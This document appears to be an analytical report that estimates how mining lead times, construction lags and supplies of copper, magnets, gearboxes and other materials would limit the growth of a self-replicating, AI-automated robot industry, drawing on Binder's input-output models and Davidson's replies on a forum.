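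Short-lived plants can be lighter, which leaves less to build. For example, one design for an aluminium smelting pot only has to last a year, because a fast-growing economy would soon have many newer pots. The pot makes about 810 tonnes of aluminium a year and contains 27 tonnes of steel, 45 tonnes of carbon blocks, 25 tonnes of firebrick and an 86-tonne concrete base.

Several other assumptions shorten the times: robots are plentiful, all the suppliers are next door, and each part arrives just when the builders need it. Binder tests longer transport delays separately. Another assumption is that every plant works as designed as soon as it starts, with no ramp-up to fix mistakes. This could be reasonable for the thousandth copy of a pot, but it is hardly reasonable for the first.

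The day or two for materials also depends on stocks. Carbon blocks take several weeks to bake, so a builder can get them within two days only from a stock made earlier. A loop that doubles every year could easily keep such a stock, but one that doubled every two weeks, as Binder's solar system nearly does, would have to set aside several times its current needs.

In early 2020, thousands of workers in Wuhan built the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan hospital in about ten days, working around the clock with prefabricated rooms. A hospital is much simpler to start up than a smelter, and the builders could draw on the stocks of a very large construction industry. Still, the project suggests that assembly in a week or two is possible when every part is ready and there are enough workers. If so, the nine months at Arcadia mostly reflect limits on labour, supply and organisation.

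Binder's times cover plants, and none of the three parts includes finding ore, digging down to it or draining the ground. If the mill in the compressed schedules took three weeks instead of nine months, the open pit would still need 11 months and the deep mine 37.

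## How much a delay slows exponential growth

When Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* appeared on an online forum, a reader objected that mines take far too long for robots to double every year, citing figures close to the IEA's averages, in which more than a decade passes before construction begins. Davidson answered that even if a mine always took three years, the number of robots could still double every year if builders started enough mines in each three-year cycle to have eight times as many at the end of it. This would take more of the robots' labour, but Davidson thought it feasible because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's equipment.

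A self-replicating industry that doubles every year is eight times as large after three years and 1,024 times as large after ten. To keep up that pace, it has to start building mines now for the size it will be when they open. Suppose mines make up 4% of the value of its capital, meaning its robots, factories and other equipment. If mines took three years, the industry would have to start eight times its current mining capacity, which would cost about a third of the value of all its capital. It could manage that, but three years covers little more than construction. If a mine takes ten years, the industry has to start about a thousand times its current mining capacity, which would cost 40 times the value of all its capital. It could not pay for that out of its own production, so it would have to grow more slowly.

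### The lag formula

Suppose a loop has capital worth K and reinvests everything it makes. Without delays, it adds gK of new capital a year, so it grows at the rate g.

Now suppose that one kind of capital makes up a share s of the total and has a lag of L years, the time between committing resources to it and its first use. If the loop grows steadily at a rate r, it will be e^(rL) times as large when that capital comes into use. It will then need to add r × s × K × e^(rL) of it per year, and it has to pay for this now. The payments for all kinds of capital must add up to gK. Dividing by K gives:

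r × Σ s e^(rL) = g

Without lags, every e^(rL) equals 1, and since the shares add up to 1, r equals g. A longer lag makes the sum larger and r smaller. The equation has no simple solution because r appears both inside and outside the exponentials, but a computer or a few rounds of trial and error will find r.

The table shows results for g = 0.8 a year, with mines at 4% of capital and no lag for anything else. These values illustrate the formula and don't come from any published model.

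| Lag for mines (years) | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Share of investment going into mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 58% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 70% |

The second row supports Davidson's conclusion. A three-year lag for mines lengthens the doubling time by only about ten weeks, and even if all the loop's capital took three years to come into use, the loop would double every 2.2 years. Longer lags slow growth much more but don't stop it. With mines that take 16 years to open, the loop doubles in less than three years, though 70% of its investment goes to mines that won't open for a long time.

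A long lag slows growth even if mines are a small share of capital. With a ten-year lag, the doubling time is 1.6 years if mines are 1% of capital, 2.0 years if they are 4% and 2.4 years if they are 10%. A tenfold increase in the share lengthens the doubling time by only half, because slightly slower growth greatly reduces the number of mines the loop has to start in advance.

The last two rows of the table overstate the slowdown because they assume that builders pay for the whole mine on the first day. In practice, most of the money is spent during construction. Suppose a tenth of the cost goes on drilling and studies ten years before opening, and the rest goes on construction, on average 1.3 years before opening. The doubling time is then 1.4 years instead of 2.0. A builder who can do the early work cheaply at many sites therefore loses much less growth than one who pays the full cost at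 the start.

The forum reader also asked who would finance the mines if AI pushed up interest rates. Davidson agreed that higher rates would raise the cost, but expected builders to have enormous revenues and to make most of the equipment themselves. The formula already includes this cost, so counting high interest rates as a further obstacle would count the same delay twice. A dollar spent on robots instead of a mine would have grown to e^(rL) dollars by the time the mine opened, which is what an investor charging interest at the rate r would want back.

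### Why past growth is a poor guide

Forethought argues in a footnote to the essay that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. Davidson added in the discussion that sceptics should explain why shortages that have not stopped growth so far would stop faster growth. More robots would also mean more labour for mining.

The lag formula provides such an explanation. An economy growing at 3% a year is 1.6 times as large after 16 years, so mining companies need to prepare for only modestly higher demand. If they underestimate it, prices rise for a few years. An economy that doubled every year would be about 65,000 times as large after 16 years. History is therefore good evidence that people can find more ore and replace scarce metals, but it doesn't show whether mines that take 16 years to open could keep up with an economy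 that doubles every year or two.

### Binder's model of steady growth

Binder's 2026 study starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. In a made-up economy with a single industry, for example, the industry produces $100 of goods a year, uses up $50 of them as inputs and spends $10 replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining $40 can become new equipment. If producing $100 of goods takes $50 of equipment, the stock of equipment grows at a rate of 40/50, or 0.8 a year.

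The study does this for 398 industries at once. If x is the list of what each industry produces, the balance is:

x = Ax + Dx + rBx

A gives the inputs each industry uses, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. The fastest possible steady growth rate is the largest r that satisfies the equation with every industry producing something. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this approach in the 1930s. The solution also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, in which machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

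*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for several levels of equipment use. The table below shows the main results, converted into doubling times. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Current hours (years) | Day and night, with maintenance stops (years) | Every hour of the year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace all workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
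| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment and buildings arrive with a lag | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The share of output reinvested, shown in the last row, matters as much as any delay. Davidson said in the forum discussion that the one-year estimate assumes complete reinvestment, while people today consume about 80% of output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. A small group determined to outgrow everyone else could reinvest a larger share than a country that has to feed its people.

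These doubling times don't depend on anything peculiar to the United States. Assuming free labour and today's working hours, data for 16 rich countries give doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years, with Germany the slowest. This range leaves out Britain and Ireland, whose figures are unreliable.

Growth slows only slightly if metal mines need more equipment per tonne. The study projects that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much over the first several doublings, as ore grades fall, and that mines for iron and other ores will need about 1.5 times as much. Together these changes lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly eight days. The large effects come from oil and gas. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed ten times the equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.32 a year, a doubling time of 2.2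 years.

An economy could replace the fossil fuels, but the replacements also slow growth. At projected 2030 costs, the study finds a doubling time of 1.4 years for nuclear power and 1.5 for solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not last the night, so a fully solar economy would have to either add batteries, which would slow its growth further, or stop many of its machines after dark.

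### Half a year for buildings

The third row of the table uses an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Each lag is averaged over all the spending on a project. Builders pour the foundations early and install the last machines just before opening, so if a factory takes a year to build, the average dollar is spent about six months before it opens. According to the study, round-the-clock robot crews should finish structures in three to six months. That would make the lag two or three months, so the six-month assumption is cautious for factories.

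A longer lag for structures slows growth considerably, because they account for about half of all capital. The study gives these results for day-and-night operation with an equipment lag of about five weeks:

| Lag for structures (years) | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.4 |

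Like the simple formula, the full model handles lags by multiplying each entry in B by e^(rL). The two give similar growth rates. For a two-year lag on structures and none on equipment, the formula gives 0.46 and the full model gives 0.49.

An average mine takes 2.6 years to construct, so the average dollar of construction spending is spent about 1.3 years before the mine is finished. Even if every structure in the economy took as long to build as a mine, the doubling time would be under a year and a half. Binder's conclusion that growth could still be fast therefore holds even if construction is this slow.

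The model's result is less reliable once the dozen years that usually come before a mine's construction are counted. The model has one lag for structures and another for everything else, so it allows no more time for a new copper mine than for a new car factory. The first table in this section is a better guide to the effect of those earlier years. It suggests a doubling time of 2.0 to 2.8 years if builders had to pay for mines at the start of a 10- or 16-year wait, and a shorter one if they paid most of the money later.

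### The first doubling

All these growth rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops, offices and houses for fast growth, and too few machine factories and smelters. Binder therefore built a second model, with 71 industries, that starts from the current US economy. It finds the fastest route to the right mix while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

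Energy supply expands the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Machinery and metals start so small that they can double within months. The table gives the years until energy supply first doubles, assuming factories run day and night and all capital has the same lag.

| Largest share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
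|---|---|---|---|
| All above current consumption | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder's most plausible range for the first doubling of electricity is four to five years. The second doubling takes another 2.3 years with half the output reinvested and a half-year lag. In the shorter account of the results, Binder rounds these to about four years and two years.

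A delay sets growth back more at the start than later. In the top row, a lag of six months postpones the first doubling by 20 months, because the model starts with no new capital under construction and many expansions have to happen one after another. For example, the economy needs more machine tools before it can make many more turbines, and each step adds a delay. In steady growth, the next machine tools and turbines are already under construction.

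The longest lag in these results is one year, which is again short for a mine. Copper shows why mining lead times could matter even to a whole economy. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and roughly 800 million tonnes are in use. Doubling the amount in use over four years would take 200 million tonnes a year, almost nine times what mines produce now. A growing robot industry could manage with much less, because it would not have to duplicate the wiring in every house and could use aluminium for many purposes. But it would probably still need far more new copper than the mines now under construction can supply, since their owners planned them for an economy growing by a few per cent a year.

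Binder's four to five years therefore depend on opening mines much faster than companies do now, expanding existing mines, or replacing the metals with the longest lead times. The compressed schedules in "Which delays automation could shorten" suggest that a government could open shallow mines in time. Deep mines would take about three years even under ideal conditions, so few would contribute much to the first doubling.

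### Scarce materials inside the averages

Binder's tables give copper, nickel, lead and zinc a single entry in the results on costlier mining, and group rare earths with iron and gold. Such averages can hide a shortage of one material. For example, a loop with twice the iron it needs but no dysprosium still can't make the most heat-resistant magnets.

The lag formula suggests that the capital needed for a minor material's mines would not, by itself, seriously slow growth. If the mines for one material make up only 0.01% of the loop's capital and take ten years to open, the doubling time rises from 0.87 to 0.97 years, or by less than six weeks. The increase is small because starting far more of these mines than the loop currently needs takes little of its capital.

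In this example, however, the loop would need about 1,200 times as much of that mining capacity open or in preparation as it currently uses. Neither the formula nor the input-output model includes a limit on the number of deposits. A shortage of deposits could soon limit growth for dysprosium, which has few good clay deposits, but is unlikely to do so for iron for a long time.

The models also overstate the problem by assuming that every product will keep its current materials, so that robots would always need dysprosium. A builder could choose materials partly by how soon they would be available, and switch to magnets without dysprosium or to motors without magnets. A material could delay the replication loop for long only if it were both slow to obtain and hard to replace. Copper and the rare earths, the usual examples, both have substitutes for most uses in a factory.

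### A small group is not a small economy

In an input-output model, a small economy with the right mix of industries grows as fast as a large one, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies its maximum rate to economies that start from scratch as well as to existing ones. Binder also uses a simpler calculation, without construction lags, to show how a small start affects the timing. Investors divert part of the existing economy's output to an automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13% of US output each year, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1%, or roughly $30 billion a year.

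With less than a hundredth of the investment, the sector therefore takes only seven years longer to reach the same size. Each halving of the starting investment adds about one doubling time, because the sector has to double once more. This is an important reason not to dismiss a group just because it is small.

The argument has two weaknesses when the group tries to supply itself. The first is that plants have a practical minimum size. The row of aluminium pots described in "Turning ore into iron, aluminium and copper" can supply 12 million humanoids a year. A group that wants ten thousand robots could build just a few pots, but it would also need a small alumina refinery, a small anode plant and similar small plants for every other material. The tables describe industries with large, efficient plants, so they probably overstate how much a small version would produce for its cost.

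Second, the automated sector in the calculation gets its first machines and materials from the existing economy. A small group would need someone to sell it these. The calculation is a good description of a company with willing suppliers, but it is little help in understanding a closed loop, which has to make its own machines and materials.

These models assume full automation, willing investors and cooperative governments, so they don't estimate how likely such growth is. A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder published by Moorhouse (2026), commented similarly that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The models are still useful for studying delays, because they show how fast growth could be if those assumptions held and only physical limits remained.

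### Steady growth and the first wait

The lag formula describes a loop that has been growing for a long time. Its doubling time of 2.0 years for ten-year mines assumes that some mines are ready to open this year because work on them began ten years ago, and that more will open each year after that. At that growth rate, the mines in preparation have 32 times the total capacity of those already open.

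A newcomer has no mines in preparation, so if its first mine takes ten years to open, it gets no metal from its own mines for ten years, even if the formula gives it a doubling time of two years afterwards. More robots would get it metal sooner only if they shortened the time it takes to open a mine. Starting a thousand mines at once would give it more metal after ten years, but wouldn't shorten the wait.

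The first wait can also recur. If the newcomer starts a single mine and waits for its metal before starting more, and those also take ten years, the next batch opens in year 20. To grow steadily from year 10, it has to start more mines every year during the first wait, when it has no metal of its own to use or sell. Outside money could fund the drilling and permit applications, but construction would also need steel, copper and machines from outside suppliers.

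A closed loop has to wait for its slowest essential material. A copper mine that opens in two years is of little use if the loop also needs a nickel mine that takes eight, unless the machines can be redesigned to work without nickel. The first refinery of each kind then has to ramp up. An average mine lead time of 16 years can therefore be an underestimate for a group that needs many different mines, although picking the easiest deposits would make each mine faster than average.

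Existing economies don't face this wait in the same way because they already have working mines, refineries and scrapyards, and can move metal from cars and buildings to robots while new mines are under construction. For them, slow mines mainly reduce the growth rate, as in the formula. This also explains why the same ten-year delay can look minor to Binder and decisive to the forum reader. Binder asks whether an industrial explosion would happen at all, and calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work.

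The length of a delay matters much more in a race. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a newcomer that waits ten years for its first metal falls about a thousandfold behind a rival that doubles every year. If the rival's own mines also take ten years and its production doubles every two years, the newcomer still falls about 32-fold behind.

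The wait could be far shorter for a group with permits, a good deposit and plenty of robots. The compressed schedules, which assume ideal conditions, give 15 months to the first copper concentrate from an open pit and 37 months from a deep mine. A rival doubling every year would grow 2.4-fold or 8.5-fold in that time. The group could make up for the shorter delay by growing slightly faster later, but the longer delay would be hard to make up unless the rival stopped growing.

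A newcomer that relies on its own new mines must therefore wait the full lead time once, however fast it can grow afterwards. It can grow in the meantime only by using metal from mines that others have already opened, as discussed in "How many robots existing metal supplies could build".

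## How many robots existing metal supplies could build

A group that buys its materials needs a new mine only when existing mines, refineries and scrapyards can't sell it enough. For most metals, that point is a long way off. Refineries produced enough copper in 2025 for nearly five billion humanoid robots, but that year's output of NdFeB magnets would supply only about 70 million.

### World output and the needs of robots

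Refineries produced an estimated 29 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to *Copper*, a yearly summary from the U.S. Geological Survey (Flanagan, 2026). Mines supplied about 23 million tonnes, and most of the rest came from scrap. Production was 74 million tonnes for new aluminium (Merrill, 2026, *Aluminum*) and 1,849 million tonnes for crude steel (worldsteel, 2026, *World Steel in Figures 2026*).

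Thunder Said Energy's *Global polysilicon production capacity?* puts world polysilicon output at a little over 1.4 million tonnes. SunSirs' *China's Polysilicon Market Expected to Maintain Stable Operations in the Short Term* (2026) reports 1.319 million tonnes for China, and Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025) puts China's share of 2024 output at 93.5%. Together these imply a similar world total of 1.41 million tonnes.

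Magnet output is less certain. The IEA expects demand for the four magnet rare earths to grow by a third from 2024 and pass 120,000 tonnes in 2030, which implies demand of about 90,000 tonnes in 2024. At the IEA's ratio of 18 tonnes of rare earths to 57 tonnes of magnets, that would make 285,000 tonnes of magnets. The true figure is lower because some of these rare earths go into ceramics, displays and other products. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that ten billion humanoids would use 186 years of magnet production. If each contains 3.6 kilograms of magnets, that implies production of about 194,000 tonnes a year. The research firm IDTechEx forecasts that output will pass 300,000 tonnes by 2034, which is consistent with a figure between these two estimates. The tables below use 250,000 tonnes.

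The figure of 3.6 kilograms of magnets per robot comes from Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*, which forecasts that 890,000 humanoids will use about 3,200 tonnes of magnets in 2030. The motor of an electric car contains about as much as one robot. The other amounts are for the 70-kilogram robot described earlier. Percentages are shares of world output in 2025.

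| Material | Per robot | 1 million robots a year | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 25 kg | 25,000 t (0.001%) | 250,000 t (0.01%) | 2.5 million t (0.1%) |
| Aluminium | 21 kg | 21,000 t (0.03%) | 210,000 t (0.3%) | 2.1 million t (2.8%) |
| Copper | 6 kg | 6,000 t (0.02%) | 60,000 t (0.2%) | 600,000 t (2.1%) |
| Polysilicon | 5 g | 5 t (under 0.001%) | 50 t (0.004%) | 500 t (0.04%) |
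| NdFeB magnets | 3.6 kg | 3,600 t (1.4%) | 36,000 t (14%) | 360,000 t (144%) |

Magnets would run short long before anything else. Ten million robots would use a seventh of the world's magnet supply, but no more than 0.3% of the supply of any other material in the table.

The factories and power plants behind the robots use far more metal than the robots do. The next table adds the 5 tonnes of plant per robot from the earlier example, along with the polysilicon in its 28 kilowatts of solar panels. It assumes that the plant's motors contain no rare earths.

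| Material | Per robot with plant | 1 million robots a year | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 4,525 kg | 4.5 million t (0.2%) | 45 million t (2.4%) | 453 million t (24%) |
| Aluminium | 321 kg | 320,000 t (0.4%) | 3.2 million t (4.3%) | 32 million t (43%) |
| Copper | 206 kg | 210,000 t (0.7%) | 2.1 million t (7.1%) | 21 million t (71%) |
| Polysilicon | 56 kg | 56,000 t (4%) | 560,000 t (40%) | 5.6 million t (400%) |
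| NdFeB magnets | 3.6 kg | 3,600 t (1.4%) | 36,000 t (14%) | 360,000 t (144%) |

Polysilicon now has the largest share, but it is unlikely to be a bottleneck. The world's polysilicon plants can make over 3 million tonnes a year, more than twice what they sold in 2025, so idle plants could supply the panels for almost 30 million robots a year. Experienced builders such as Daqo can also add plants quickly, and the quartz needed to supply them is abundant.

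A group that buys finished metal would also need less material than the example assumes, because 23 of the 28 kilowatts of panels are for powering the group's own smelters. Without those panels, each robot would require about 10 kilograms of polysilicon and 80 kilograms of copper. Ten million robots a year would then take 7% of the world's polysilicon and under 3% of its copper, so magnets would again be the scarcest material.

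Some published warnings sound more alarming because they concern far more robots. Ryan Castilloux of Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global that ten billion humanoids would take more than 100 times the current yearly output of magnets, over 10 times that of lithium and four times that of copper. The copper estimate is doubtful. An S&P study cited in the same article estimates that ten billion robots would need 16.5 million tonnes of extra copper, less than a fifth of Castilloux's figure, but that is under 2 kilograms per robot and looks too low. A small group could do a great deal with a thousandth as many robots. By Adamas's figure, the magnets for those ten million would take the world's factories about ten weeks to make.

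### Doublings before prices rise sharply

A group's purchases affect the price long before they use up the supply. How much depends on how readily producers make more and other buyers use less. Suppose a 10% higher price brings about 1% more supply and makes other buyers use about 1% less, which is plausible for many metals within a year. If x is the group's purchases as a share of previous output, and P is the new price divided by the old one, supply and demand balance when:

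P^0.1 − P^−0.1 = x

| New purchases as a share of output | Price |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% higher |
| 1% | 5% higher |
| 5% | 28% higher |
| 10% | 65% higher |
| 20% | 2.7 times as high |

By this rough measure, a buyer of 0.1% of a market barely affects the price, while a buyer of 10% raises it sharply. Going from 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold increase, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings. A replication loop that doubles every year could therefore grow on purchased metal for 6.6 years, and one that doubles every two years for 13. If the market grows by 3% a year, the first figure rises by only about four months.

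| Material (robots with plant) | Robots a year at 0.1% of output | Robots a year at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| NdFeB magnets | 70,000 | 7 million |
| Copper | 140,000 | 14 million |
| Aluminium | 230,000 | 23 million |
| Steel | 410,000 | 41 million |

A loop that doubles every year will have made about 14 million robots in total by the time it is making 7 million a year. If those robots work nearly around the clock at human speed, they can do the work of more than 50 million people with 40-hour weeks, roughly a third of the American workforce. A group could therefore become a major industrial power before its purchases reached a tenth of any metal market.

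Starting at a lower production rate allows more doublings before reaching the same limit. A group that makes 1,000 robots a year needs almost 13 doublings to reach 7 million. Buying all the world's magnets instead of 10% would add only 3.3 more doublings.

The group can also start opening mines while it is still buying metal. If it starts a mine when its purchases are 0.1% of the market and doubles every year, it has 6.6 years before its purchases reach 10%. The Arcadia lithium mine took about that long from first drilling to trial production. A mine with the average lead time of 16 years would open more than nine years too late. The group would also have to plan its mines for a hundred times the metal it needs when it starts them.

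### What happened in past price surges

Lithium is the closest recent case of a large new use entering a metal market. Its price more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026, which the IEA attributes to strong demand for energy-storage batteries and tight supply. Yet according to the USGS, world lithium consumption rose by 20% in 2025 and production by 31%. Yearly totals can hide a shortage that develops late in the year, and CATL's Jianxiawo mine, with about 3% of world supply, stopped in August 2025. Buyers may also have stocked up because they feared a shortage. A new buyer could face a doubled price even while output is growing quickly.

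Rare earths have had several surges. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, gives yearly average prices for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main raw material for magnets:

| Year | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2022 | 124 |
| 2023 | 75 |
| 2024 | 55 |
| 2025 | 69 |

The price then climbed from about $60 per kilogram in July 2025 to over $120 in February 2026, according to S&P Global (which gives the prices in thousands of dollars per kilogram, evidently meaning per tonne). The consultant Chris Berry told S&P that the rise was a sign that manufacturers were preparing to make more robots. Robots can hardly have used enough to cause it, because Argus puts their current magnet use below 35 tonnes a year, about 0.01% of world output. Expectations of future demand and China's export controls may have contributed.

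The largest surge followed China's export quotas of 2010, when some rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold. Japan responded with programmes to use less, and its total demand for rare earths fell by 30%. The 2022 price peak also faded within two years. High prices increase supply and reduce use, but a robot industry that doubles every year would need a response of that size repeatedly.

A robot builder could afford such prices. At American prices in 2025, the steel, aluminium and copper in one robot and its plant cost about $12,000, and its magnets perhaps $240. If all of these prices tripled, the total would be about $37,000, while Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot does $240,000 of work a year. Other magnet buyers could afford such prices too. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, so car makers would keep buying until prices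 were many times higher. The table of price rises therefore probably understates the effect for magnets.

### Gearboxes run short before metals

A group that buys components as well as metals would run short of components much sooner than metals. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, compared the parts in a typical humanoid with the world's yearly output of each part. Their robot uses six planetary and four cycloidal gearboxes, two kinds of precision reducer. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. The last two rows of the table use the metal figures from this section.

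| Part or material | Humanoids a year if robots took all of it |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gearboxes (for wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, precise position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| NdFeB magnets | about 70 million |
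| Copper, without plant | almost 5 billion |

Half a million humanoids is about 30 times the roughly 16,000 that factories made in 2025, yet their magnets would take only 0.7% of world output. Other industries need gearboxes too, so the practical limit is lower. A group that could get a tenth of the gearbox supply could build at most 50,000 robots a year. Hands with many joints would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus has around 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could at least triple the number of gearboxes per robot.

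The gearbox limit is also easier to raise. A gearbox factory needs no ore deposit or clean room, and its machines work to micrometre tolerances, which are much looser than those in chip making. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a sudden surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. This assumes ordinary human workers and managers. A loop with spare robots and machine tools could add gearbox factories faster.

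Building 5 to 15 million humanoids a year would take 7–22% of today's magnet output. Magnet supply would therefore become a serious constraint at about the stage where gearbox supply stopped being one. A group that switched to motors without rare earths could keep expanding until copper ran short, which is taken here to mean needing a tenth of the market. It would reach that threshold at about 14 million robots a year if it also built its own smelters, or 36 million if it bought finished metal.

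The limits thus appear roughly in order of how long they take to fix. Machined parts run short first, and new factories can supply those within a year or two. Mines become a limit only once production reaches millions of robots. This order applies to a group that can buy what it wants, whereas a closed loop needs its own mines from the start and has to get through the first wait described in "How much a delay slows exponential growth".

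### Scrap and recycling

Steelmakers melt about 630 million tonnes of scrap a year, according to SteelOrbis' *Global recycled steel consumption rises despite lower crude steel output in 2025*. That equals a third of world steel output. Supplying the steel for one robot's share of the plant would take about five scrapped cars, if steel makes up 60% of a 1,500-kilogram car. But steelmakers already buy this scrap, so a new buyer would have to outbid them. Copper from any wiring left in the scrap stays in the steel after melting and can make it crack during rolling.

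Aluminium scrap is easier to divert. The United States exported 2.2 million tonnes of it in 2025, over three times what its smelters made from ore. A group that outbid the foreign buyers would have enough for almost 7 million robots and their plant. But scrap contains many alloys mixed together, and silicon and iron are hard to remove, so much of it suits castings better than sheet or wire.

Copper scrap is less helpful than its share of the market suggests. It provides about 30% of American supply, but of the 920,000 tonnes recovered in 2025, 760,000 were factory offcuts from recently made copper and only 160,000 came from old products. Far more copper is in buildings, cables and machines, but their owners still want them.

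Argus Media's *China’s recycled rare earth output falls in 2024* reports that China has about 40 magnet recycling plants, with a combined capacity of over 80,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year. An average plant can produce about 2,000 tonnes a year, enough for the magnets in about 1.4 million robots. However, the IEA reports that about three-quarters of the material recyclers recover worldwide comes from factory waste, such as the dust left from cutting magnets to shape. A group could get more of that waste only if somebody made more magnets.

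Old products are a better source of additional magnets, but the magnets are hard to recover. Discarded electronics contain around 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths, enough for about 40 million robots. Most of this material is in small magnets scattered through many kinds of device, and separating them by hand costs too much. Cheap robot labour could make separation affordable more easily than it could speed up court cases over mines.

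The largest American plant that recovers rare earths from discarded components opened in Mesa, Arizona, in September 2026. Arnoldi (2026), in *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona*, reports that it can process 25,000 tonnes of components a year. Magnets are a small part of that weight. If they make up 1–5%, the plant could recover the rare earths from 250 to 1,250 tonnes of magnets a year, enough for about 70,000 to 350,000 robots before losses.

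### Stockpiles

American producers, users and metal exchanges held 450,000 tonnes of refined copper at the end of 2025, up from 123,000 a year earlier, probably because traders had imported metal ahead of possible tariffs. That is enough copper for about 2.2 million robots and their associated plant. The American aluminium industry held 1.8 million tonnes, enough aluminium for 5.6 million robots and their plant. Much of this copper and aluminium keeps factories running between deliveries, so owners would sell only part of it at ordinary prices.

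Government magnet reserves are tiny by comparison. The United States planned to buy at most 450 tonnes of NdFeB magnet block in the 2025 fiscal year, enough for 125,000 robots. Governments also keep such reserves for emergencies. Project Vault, a newer American stockpile, covers rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals, and filling it means competing with other buyers.

A group could also build its own reserve of magnets before prices rise. Magnets for ten million robots would weigh 36,000 tonnes and cost about $2.4 billion at 2025 prices. Buying them over four years would take 3.6% of world output each year, compared with 14% if the group bought them all in one year. Magnets keep well in storage if their coating protects them from damp.

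Fast growth soon uses up any reserve. If a loop doubles every year, a reserve equal to this year's purchases covers half of next year's needs, or a quarter of the following year's. A stockpile is therefore best for covering a short interruption or the last months before a mine opens.

### Idle smelters and furnaces

The world has far more capacity to make steel and polysilicon than it uses. OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* puts steel capacity at 2,445 million tonnes in 2025, of which mills used 76%. The last column shows how many robots and their plant the unused capacity could supply.

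| Material | Capacity (million t a year) | Output in 2025 | Unused | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 2,445 | 1,849 | about 600 | 130 million |
| Polysilicon | over 3 | 1.4 | over 1.6 | almost 30 million |
| Aluminium | 79.7 | 74 | 5.7 | 18 million |

Some of these plants could start again quickly. A mill in Illinois stopped in September 2025, but its owner planned to keep it ready to run (Tuck 2026, *Iron and Steel*). It can make 2.7 million tonnes a year, enough for 600,000 robots and their plant. One leading Chinese polysilicon producer shut all its plants in early 2026 because too much polysilicon was already in storage (OPIS, *China’s Polysilicon Prices Slide in Q1 on Inventory Stockpiles and Policy Ambiguity*).

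Aluminium smelters take longer to restart, since workers have to reheat the pots and often reline them first. In August 2025, the owner of a smelter in South Carolina announced that it would restart more than 50,000 tonnes of yearly capacity and reach full production by mid-2026. American smelters made 660,000 tonnes in 2025, half their capacity. Running the other half would take about 1.1 gigawatts of cheap, steady power.

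A restarted furnace also needs ore. If every idle steel furnace ran on new iron, mines would have to produce over 40% more iron. The idle copper smelters outside China already have too little concentrate. Spare capacity is therefore most useful for polysilicon, whose raw material is common rock, and least useful for copper.

### Buying a working mine

Buying a mine that already produces is the fastest way to own one. Seventeen mines supply over 99% of American copper, so the average mine produces nearly 60,000 tonnes a year. That is enough copper for ten million robots, or for about 290,000 robots and the plant that goes with them. Mountain Pass, the rare-earth mine in California, produced concentrate containing 51,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2025. Neodymium and praseodymium made up 16% of those oxides, which could supply magnets for over 5 million robots a year if little was lost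 in refining.

The new owner may still lack a refinery. American plants made only 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, though that was double the 2024 total. The United States also has just two smelters for copper concentrate and exports about a third of the copper it mines as concentrate.

Buying a mine changes who gets its metal but adds none to the world's supply. The mine's former customers have to buy elsewhere, so the price rises much as it would if the group had bought the metal on the market. The mine's output may also be committed to those customers for years ahead. Owning the mine does give the group metal at cost and a site where it can expand without finding a new deposit.

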